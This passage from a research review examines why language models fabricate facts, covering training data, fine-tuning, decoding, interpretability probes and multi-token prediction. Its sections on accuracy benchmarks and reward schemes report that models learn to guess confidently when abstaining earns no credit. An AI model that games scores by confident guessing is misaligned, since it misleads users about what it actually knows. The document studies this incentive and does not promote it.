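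The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only required adding 1 each turn, stayed accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running total failed. Neither task requires recalling facts from training. Zhao and colleagues' biographies also had far fewer errors than the worst of these histories, so one false claim in ten may be too few to produce the same effect.

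Reasoning before answering doesn't protect models from every kind of error earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers to a question in the conversation and then asked the question again. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37 per cent when the wrong answers appeared as the model's own earlier replies, and by 39 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. All three became less accurate, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

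Unlike the running total, the planted answer concerned the same question the model had to answer, so it could compete directly with the right one. Seven smaller models often copied it. On difficult science questions with four options, random errors would match the planted answer a third of the time. The actual share was between 45 and 87 per cent after two planted replies, and between 75 and 99 per cent after ten. Nam and colleagues had chosen these wrong answers at random, so the models weren't just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

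A model's accuracy without the planted answers was only weakly related to its accuracy with them, so a model could still get questions wrong that it normally got right. This is good evidence that a prefix can override the answer a model would otherwise give, but repeating a question after several wrong replies is a much stronger influence than one false date in a biography. The test also used problems with fixed answers, so it doesn't show how often an earlier mistake leads a model to invent a new fact.

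## Experiments that change what the model has learned

Changing the decoder or the prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged. Other experiments change the weights by altering the training data or the rewards, while the model still writes one token at a time. If token-by-token writing determined the rate of fabrication, these changes would make little difference.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem links fabrication to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, starting with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The training data were film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated record counted as a hallucination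 if it wasn't in the full set of true records.

Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by copying each record a random number of times before drawing the training sample. They took the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few records many copies and most records very few. As they changed the shape of this distribution to raise the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

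The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a rate of 50 per cent with 100 per cent singletons is possible only if miscalibration is also large. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. But they used the theorem as a guide and didn't check it term by term, because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models. Bigram models also make errors unrelated to rare facts. Because they choose the year from the genre alone, they can join the start of one record to the end of another, even if they have seen both many times.

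Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers (trained them further after pretraining) on invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Again, the models trained on fewer singletons hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. However, the training sets were all the same size, so those with more repetition described fewer people, and some of the improvement may come from having less to learn.

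### Repeating some of the training examples

Miao and Kearns tested the other half of the theorem by changing the calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In the bigram models, they counted a subset of the training records twice. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doing it for all 5,000 made no difference, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

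In the transformer T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by about 40 per cent. Late repetition also reduced hallucination in T5-Large, but increased it in GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, whose decoder-only design is closer to that of current chatbots. In those two models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating examples at both stages did not reduce hallucination in any of the four models.

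Miao and Kearns think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so plain sampling reaches the uncertain ones less often. If so, the benefit depends on who chooses the subject. They measured hallucination by letting the model write about anyone, and repetition probably made it write about the repeated people more often. When they also asked for particular facts about particular people, T5-Small's error rate stayed about the same after the repetition began, but kept falling without it. Most users choose the subject themselves, so this second measure is closer to ordinary use.

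### Confident errors about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked when such errors first appear. They trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people and repeatedly measured the probability it assigned to each person's birthplace, employer and other details. The test biographies used wordings the model hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't do well just by reciting a memorized sentence.

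The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only how common each answer was overall, such as how many people came from Shanghai. Its performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional in length to the number of people. After that, it began to link individuals to their own details.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who weren't in the training data. The best prediction for such a person gives each birthplace a probability equal to its overall frequency. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to predict specific wrong details, with too much confidence, about people it hadn't been trained on.

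This overconfidence hardly changes the error rate under plain sampling, as Das and Srivastava's counting argument implies, because almost any birthplace the model generates for someone absent from its training data will be wrong. But if the model spreads its probability evenly, a decoder or later training could use that uncertainty to make it abstain. Zucchet and colleagues' model still kept some of this signal, since it was less confident about people absent from its training data than about those in it.

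In T5-Small, the extra confidence probably fell on true biographies that the model had read many times, whereas here it fell on false claims.

### Why a model gives one wrong answer and not another

A model that is overconfident about a stranger must have some reason to prefer one wrong detail to another. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace the choice to associations in the training data. Most long prefixes occur only once in training, so a model can't store a separate continuation for each. It relies instead on subsequences, which are small sets of tokens from the prefix that keep their order but need not be adjacent. Sun and colleagues measure the association between a subsequence s and an output o as

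Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s is in the prompt) / P(o) ]

If an output appears in 1 per cent of all answers but in 20 per cent of answers to prompts that contain s, Ψ is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0. Under a simplifying assumption of independence, the associations add up. A false answer is then more likely than a true one of similar overall frequency if its total association with the prompt is stronger.

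In one example, the open model Olmo-7B had to name a successful singer born in New York. When the text reached "El", a correct continuation was "vis Crespo", but the model wrote "ton John". Elton John wasn't born in New York. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made his name more likely, presumably because he wrote songs for that film. The explanation also applies to the earlier mix-up between Gayle Forman and Nicholas Sparks.

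Sun and colleagues looked for the subsequence of a prompt that triggers a hallucination by replacing other parts of the prompt and checking whether the same false output came back. They gave GPT-4o the web address of a scientific paper from 2014 and asked for a summary. GPT-4o described a different, well-known paper from that year, on a training method called Adam. When they kept fragments of the address and replaced the rest with random tokens, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper.

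Researchers kept half of each prompt and replaced the other half in four different ways, across seven kinds of task. The false output returned 46.5 per cent of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 per cent of the time in Olmo. When they used the best existing method to choose which half to keep, the figures were 19.8 and 27.5 per cent.

Olmo's pretraining data are public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the associations there. For each subsequence, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the subsequence led the model to reproduce the false output.

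The correlation fits the idea that the errors come from the training data, but it doesn't test whether the data caused them. A name that is common in documents of every kind would score high on both measures without any special link to the prompt. A stronger test would be to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model. Sun and colleagues also use their account to explain snowballing, since an earlier false claim is another subsequence that can make a matching falsehood likely.

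### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Pretraining experiments are expensive with large models, so researchers more often change what a model learns through fine-tuning. This can damage the model's memory of facts it has already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in helped only partly. The researchers reproduced the forgetting in a toy network with no attention layers, and concluded that new facts overwrite old ones in the layers that store them.

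Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a larger experiment on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using real facts about people, places and organisations. They first tested what the model already knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36 per cent of facts. For another 17 per cent, only sampling ever produced a correct answer. When asked what Scott McGrew does, for example, the model answered "film director" or "actor" under greedy decoding, but sampling sometimes produced the right answer, "journalist".

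They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions whose answers weren't in any of them. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them all and its test accuracy fell. A straight line described the results well:

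accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. After complete training, the formula gives an accuracy of 44.2 per cent if all the training facts were known and 28.6 per cent if all were unknown. Long training on unknown facts alone also damaged the model's recall of the facts it had known best. It correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the test questions in its best-known group after short training on unknown facts, but only 55.8 per cent after long training.

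Overwriting could explain this result, but Gekhman and colleagues favour a different, though compatible, explanation. They argue that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. In support, they found that training on the locations of unfamiliar places also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company, though by a smaller amount.

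In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues used training data in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With short training, this reduced right answers from 43 to 36 per cent of all test questions and wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent. The model abstained on the other 41 per cent. Extended training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. These results come from a single model and very short answers, but the change is large for an experiment that added no facts and kept the same method of generating text.

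### Choosing what the model does when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why the labels on unknown facts matter. During fine-tuning, a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can lower its loss by learning what those answers usually look like. It later gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

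In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer each model's predictions came to the pattern in its own training set.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The resulting model abstained more as questions became less familiar. As a control, they fine-tuned another model with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. That model abstained too, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. To learn when to abstain, a model therefore needs those labels on the questions it can't answer.

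Rewards had a similar effect. In two runs of reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in the first run and 0 in the second. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

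### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most public tests of language models resemble the first of those runs. Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of the popular tests they surveyed mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

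If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a model should guess only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when L is 1, 75 per cent sure when L is 3 and 90 per cent sure when L is 9.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores, so the tests favour models that guess. Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that rewards can favour guessing within one training run. The claim about the industry is harder to prove, because nobody has compared developers who used different scoring rules but were otherwise alike.

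Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with 24 per cent right against 22 per cent. But o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 26 per cent wrong because it abstained on 52 per cent. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

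If o4-mini had abstained on a random 52 per cent of the questions, it would have been wrong on about 36 per cent and right on about 12 per cent. So about 39 points of the 49-point difference in errors could come from GPT-5-mini answering fewer questions. The remaining 10 points may be because GPT-5-mini abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, or because it had learned different facts. OpenAI also trained the two models differently in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of rewards.

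### Error rates in recent models

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four larger models from 2025. They published accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), and the other percentages can be calculated from these. The table adds the two smaller models for comparison.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
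| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 28 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same share of wrong answers, but Gemini answered almost everything and was usually right, while Claude was right about half as often and abstained on a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. It is also unclear from their published scores whether the models could search the web. A model with search can look up a fact it never learned, so the scores may not measure memory alone.

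The prompt also made a difference. When Kalai and colleagues stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, with no change to the weights. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carried no penalty, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent, so it could correctly answer some of the questions on which it had abstained. But under stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

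The website Live in the Future reports that the newer GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of nearly 90 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. Both figures can be true only if the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. If it covers all the others, GPT-5.5 was wrong on a little under 39 per cent of all questions and abstained on about 5 per cent. These figures are second-hand, and rates on this test aren't comparable with those on SimpleQA.

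### The part that a fixed method can hide

All the models in the table write one token at a time, yet they get between 26 and 75 per cent of the questions wrong. Token-by-token writing therefore doesn't determine the error rate by itself, but it could still add to it. If it multiplied every model's errors by 1.2, then without it o4-mini would be wrong on 62.5 per cent of the questions instead of 75, and GPT-5-mini on about 22 per cent instead of 26. The contrast between them would look much the same.

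Training a model to abstain can also reduce errors that come from commitment. Suppose a model would have named the wrong person and then added three false details to match. If it learns to write "I don't know" instead, all four false claims disappear. Fabrication could therefore fall sharply after such training even if commitment had caused many of the false claims in long answers.

In short answers, a model has fewer chances to make errors by committing to what it has already written. Gekhman and colleagues' model usually gave only a name or a place, without reasoning first, and it was still wrong on 57 per cent of the test questions before it learned to abstain. Errors that build up over hundreds of tokens can't explain that figure. To measure how much left-to-right writing adds to the errors in longer answers, researchers would need models trained on the same data that write in different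 orders.

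## Measurements inside the model before and during a fabrication

A reader can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and wrote something else. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the network computes before it writes each token.

### Probes, features and interventions

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. The last layer's activation for the latest token determines the probability of each possible next token.

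A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. For example, they mark a few thousand of a model's answers right or wrong, then fit a weighted sum of the activation values that predicts the mark. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. But that doesn't show the model uses this information. If an activation reflects how famous a person is, a probe can use it to predict errors even if no later layer responds to it.

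A feature is a direction in the space of activations that often corresponds to something people can name, such as a sport. Researchers can find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, so the label is an interpretation.

In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and observe what it writes. They can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction, which is called steering, or copy in an activation from a run on another prompt, which is called patching. If the output changes as predicted, the feature can influence the output. But a very large change may have effects that never occur in normal use.

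### A sign of ignorance before the answer

A model can abstain at the right times only if its activations differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with probes on small Mistral and Llama models that answered using greedy decoding. On trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama (0.5 is chance). A probe on the answer itself reached 0.85 and 0.83. Much of the detectable sign of an error was therefore present before the model wrote the first token of its answer.

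The probe may only be detecting that some questions are harder than others. Probes also failed to transfer between tasks that require different skills, such as recalling facts and judging the sentiment of a review, so Orgad and colleagues reject the idea of one universal signal of truth. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) likewise argues that the signal reaches a probe by two routes. Its experiments on 12 models blocked the flow of information from key words in the question and showed that for some answers the signal comes from the answer itself, so it can't be used to warn of a fabrication before the answer exists.

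Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific sign in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown names, for all four kinds. The main unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

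The researchers then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which already refused some questions about unknown names. On 100 such questions, strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much less common. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could turn a refusal into a fabrication. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after this steering.

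The features also affected recall. A transformer uses attention heads to move information between tokens, and certain heads normally carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders built for the base model, but they also influenced refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining had already separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training linked the distinction to refusing. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, at about twice the size of the activation.

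A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations indicate that it may not know the right one. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. They measured the feature just before the answer began, using only questions that the model didn't refuse. Its activation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

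### Why a familiar name can lead to an invented fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps from such signals to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the network out of features and mapped which features strengthen or suppress others. They then tested these links by intervening in Claude itself.

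Without chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. According to the map, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in chats, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress that group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

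When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical". Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the normal activations, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

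The same features were involved in an ordinary fabrication. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse. Claude declined the same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, without any intervention.

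The Karpathy error therefore began before the first word of the title. Claude's activations indicated that the name was familiar, and this suppressed the refusal even though Claude had no reliable title to give. Once a refusal is improbable, both greedy decoding and plain sampling will usually produce some title. The fault is in the learned distribution, but post-training could fix it by making a refusal depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact, without teaching the model anything about Karpathy's papers.

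### True answers with almost no probability

In other cases the right answer may be in the weights after all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, test for this by ranking answers. For each question, they take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They first calculate K with external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model will write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They then calculate K with an internal score from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

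The researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and added the true answer if it wasn't among them.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability in three pairs, the higher "True" score in five and the higher probe score in all eight. But the probe scored "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, so a perfect ranking can depend on a very small margin.

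On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, largely because Llama's "True" scores were already good. Llama could therefore often confirm a right answer that it was unlikely to write.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would appear at least once in 1,000 draws about 95 per cent of the time, so most of these true answers were probably less likely than that. A decoder that uses only the output probabilities has little chance of finding them. These errors also come from the learned distribution, but not necessarily because the training data lacked the fact.

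Whether the 9 per cent is surprising depends on how many wrong answers the true one was ranked against. A random ranking would put the true answer first 20 per cent of the time against four wrong answers, but only about 0.5 per cent of the time against 200. The probe may also have picked up something other than truth. The right answers in its training examples came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from sampling at a high temperature, so it could have learned some of the differences between the two methods' outputs.

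Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have chosen it for 32.0 per cent of the questions, still leaving 68 per cent wrong. A better probe might detect more. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models because of the cost.

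### Answers that are already in the prompt

A model can also fail to use a fact that is in its prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small open models prompts that assigned the word "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, "banana" to another. After more filler, the model had to give the first key's word. With about 50 possible words, a random guess would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

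With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually failed. When it chose the wrong word, a probe on its last layer identified the right one 74 per cent of the time. With 512 tokens of filler, that figure fell to 39 per cent, and the right word also became harder for the model to produce. Patching showed that in the later layers, attention tended to restore the right word, while the MLP, which processes each token separately, tended to corrupt it.

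With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers restated the right pairing every 128 tokens, it got 399 right, so it could do the task when the information was close to the question. But restating a fact in the prompt requires someone to know it already. Karim and colleagues call these errors procedural hallucinations and distinguish them from invented dates and citations, which they attribute to missing knowledge. The tests were artificial, and models differed greatly: Gemma 2 2B was right 99.5 per cent of the time with 256 tokens of filler.

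### Planning a rhyme

Kalai and Vempala raise the concern that a transformer may not compute far enough ahead. Rhyming verse can test this, because a poet who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word may find that no suitable word fits. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

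Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line so that it led towards "habit" instead. Suppressing both words and strengthening a feature for "green" changed the last word only when done at the line break, not at other tokens.

The researchers then strengthened Claude's internal representation of "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, and often changed the whole line to fit it. After a first line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

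A model that writes one token at a time can therefore still prepare for a word several tokens away. Next-token training can teach this because human poets choose the earlier words of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better. Preparing for the rhyme in this way resembles, on a small scale, LeCun's proposed separation of content from wording.

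Claude could also work through a step it didn't write down. When it named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

The evidence for planning is still narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. Overall, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as proof that these mechanisms exist, and don't claim to show how common they are. The planning experiments also tested one model planning a single line ahead, so they don't show that a model can plan a long factual answer.

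Planning also can't supply a missing fact. Claude can prepare to write "rabbit" because it has learned the word and how it sounds. If a model gives all 365 birthdays equal probability, planning only lets it select one earlier and perhaps write a smoother sentence around it. Planning would reduce fabrication if the model could detect in advance that it lacked a date and choose a sentence that didn't need one, but the rhyme experiments don't test this.

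### Steering the decoder with an internal signal

If activations contain information that the output probabilities leave out, a decoder might be able to use it while the model is writing. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built such a decoder and called it DESCAPE. They first switched off the MLPs in seven neighbouring layers at a time to find which group contributed most to factual answers. For a candidate token v, their signal is

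δ(v) = log p(v) − log p′(v)

where p is the normal probability and p′ is the probability with that group switched off. The signal was high for names and numbers and near zero for words such as "the". Unusually high values were more common on false tokens than on other tokens. The decoder therefore gives a bonus to a moderately high signal and a penalty to a very high one:

score = log p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ(v) − 3) + 0.3 if δ(v) is at least 0.5 and below 3

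To avoid running the network twice for every token, a probe estimates δ from the activations.

One test question was which northern European country has had the best school test scores since 2015. Llama answered "Finland" with greedy decoding and "Estonia", the correct answer, with DESCAPE. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Finland" has a probability of 0.6 and a signal of 5, while "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2. The penalty lowers the weight of "Finland" to 0.22, and the bonus raises the weight of "Estonia" to 0.40. Like ordinary beam search, the decoder also keeps the five best partial answers at each step.

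Ryu and colleagues tested DESCAPE on biographies from three open models. The table gives the percentage of claims that known sources support.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |

The gain for Llama is large, but the other two models hardly changed. A pilot test on 100 examples suggests that the signal may account for only part of Llama's gain. With the bonus and penalty set to zero, the decoder scored 57.8, compared with 61.6 when both were on. Results on short questions were mixed. On one set, Llama's exact matches fell from 10.1 to 1.8 per cent, which Ryu and colleagues attribute partly to longer answers that fail a strict comparison.

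Llama improved without any change to its weights, so ordinary decoding was probably passing over some true continuations that the model already rated as plausible. It is hard to estimate from these scores how much knowledge went unused, because a biography can also become more accurate by leaving out risky claims. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder doesn't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it has stored but fails to use. When the fact is missing, a high signal would be more useful as a reason to abstain, but they leave abstention to future work.

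## Models trained to predict or write several tokens at once

Next-token training rewards a model only indirectly for preparing later words, but Claude sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts a line. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary autoregressive models hold a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Some newer training methods reward this preparation directly by making the model predict more of the text at each position. Others abandon left-to-right writing. If token-by-token writing causes much of the fabrication, models trained in these ways should fabricate less.

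### Extra heads on a shared trunk

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several future tokens from one position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, set out the design on which most later versions build. Most of the network forms a shared trunk, which processes the prefix once. Several output heads, each a small extra layer, then read the trunk's activations. One head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. The training loss at each position is the sum of the heads' losses:

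loss = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | prefix) − log p(xₜ₊₂ | prefix) − … − log p(xₜ₊ₙ | prefix)

After "Her birthday is", one head has to predict "March" and the next has to predict "3" without "March" as input. Both heads depend on the same trunk, so training pushes the trunk to carry information about the day as well as the month.

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that this makes training give more weight to choice points, which are tokens that are hard to predict and that determine what follows. A model that fails to predict a choice point also does badly on the tokens after it, so one failure raises several terms of the loss. They calculate that with four heads, a choice point has a weight of 10 in the loss and an inconsequential token has a weight of 4. The name "Mia" in the question about the actress would be a choice point. The extra weight could help a model choose the right name if the training data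 contain the information it needs.

DeepSeek's version predicts the additional tokens in sequence. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each additional prediction comes from a module that keeps the complete chain of earlier tokens, so the module that predicts the day already has the month. During training, the developers average the extra losses, multiply the result by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that have adopted this design.

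DeepSeek-V3 also gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so the extra training doesn't eliminate fabrication. We can't tell from those answers whether the training made fabrication less frequent.

### Code and factual questions

Gloeckle and colleagues kept the models they compared equal in size by removing one layer from the trunk for every head they added. On programming problems, the benefit grew with model size. With 13 billion parameters, training to predict four tokens at a time raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.0 to 30.5 per cent on the MBPP test and from 14.1 to 15.8 per cent on HumanEval. With 300 million parameters, it lowered the MBPP score from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent.

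The results on facts were less favourable. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of natural language, then gave them standard tests, including two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model trained to predict two tokens at once did as well as the ordinary one, and the model trained to predict four did slightly worse. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests and tests based on the probability of a given answer reveal little about how well a model generates text, and they found small improvements in summaries. But recalling a fact takes only a few tokens, so short factual questions are a reasonable test of whether recall improved.

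When a model writes a program, an early decision about how to store the data restricts every later line, and the model can usually work out a good decision from the problem and its general knowledge of programming. But a model writing a biography can't work out the person's birthday from anything else in the text, however far ahead it looks.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled count of fabrications with and without multi-token training. Scores on trivia questions are a partial substitute, because they don't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. Comparisons of accuracy can also mislead if one model was trained with more computation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's sequential modules lengthen training, and that DeepSeek didn't address this when comparing models with and without them.

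### Drafts that can't change the answer

After training, developers can delete the extra heads. The model then writes one token at a time, so any change in how often it fabricates must come from what the trunk has learned. Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that early work on predicting future tokens was meant to teach models to plan, not to let them write several tokens at once.

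Developers can also keep the extra heads to speed up generation through speculative decoding. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, and the main head checks all the drafts in one pass. Under greedy decoding, the program keeps each draft that matches the main head's most probable token. At the first mismatch, it discards the remaining drafts and uses the main head's token instead. The finished text is therefore the same as the main head would have produced alone.

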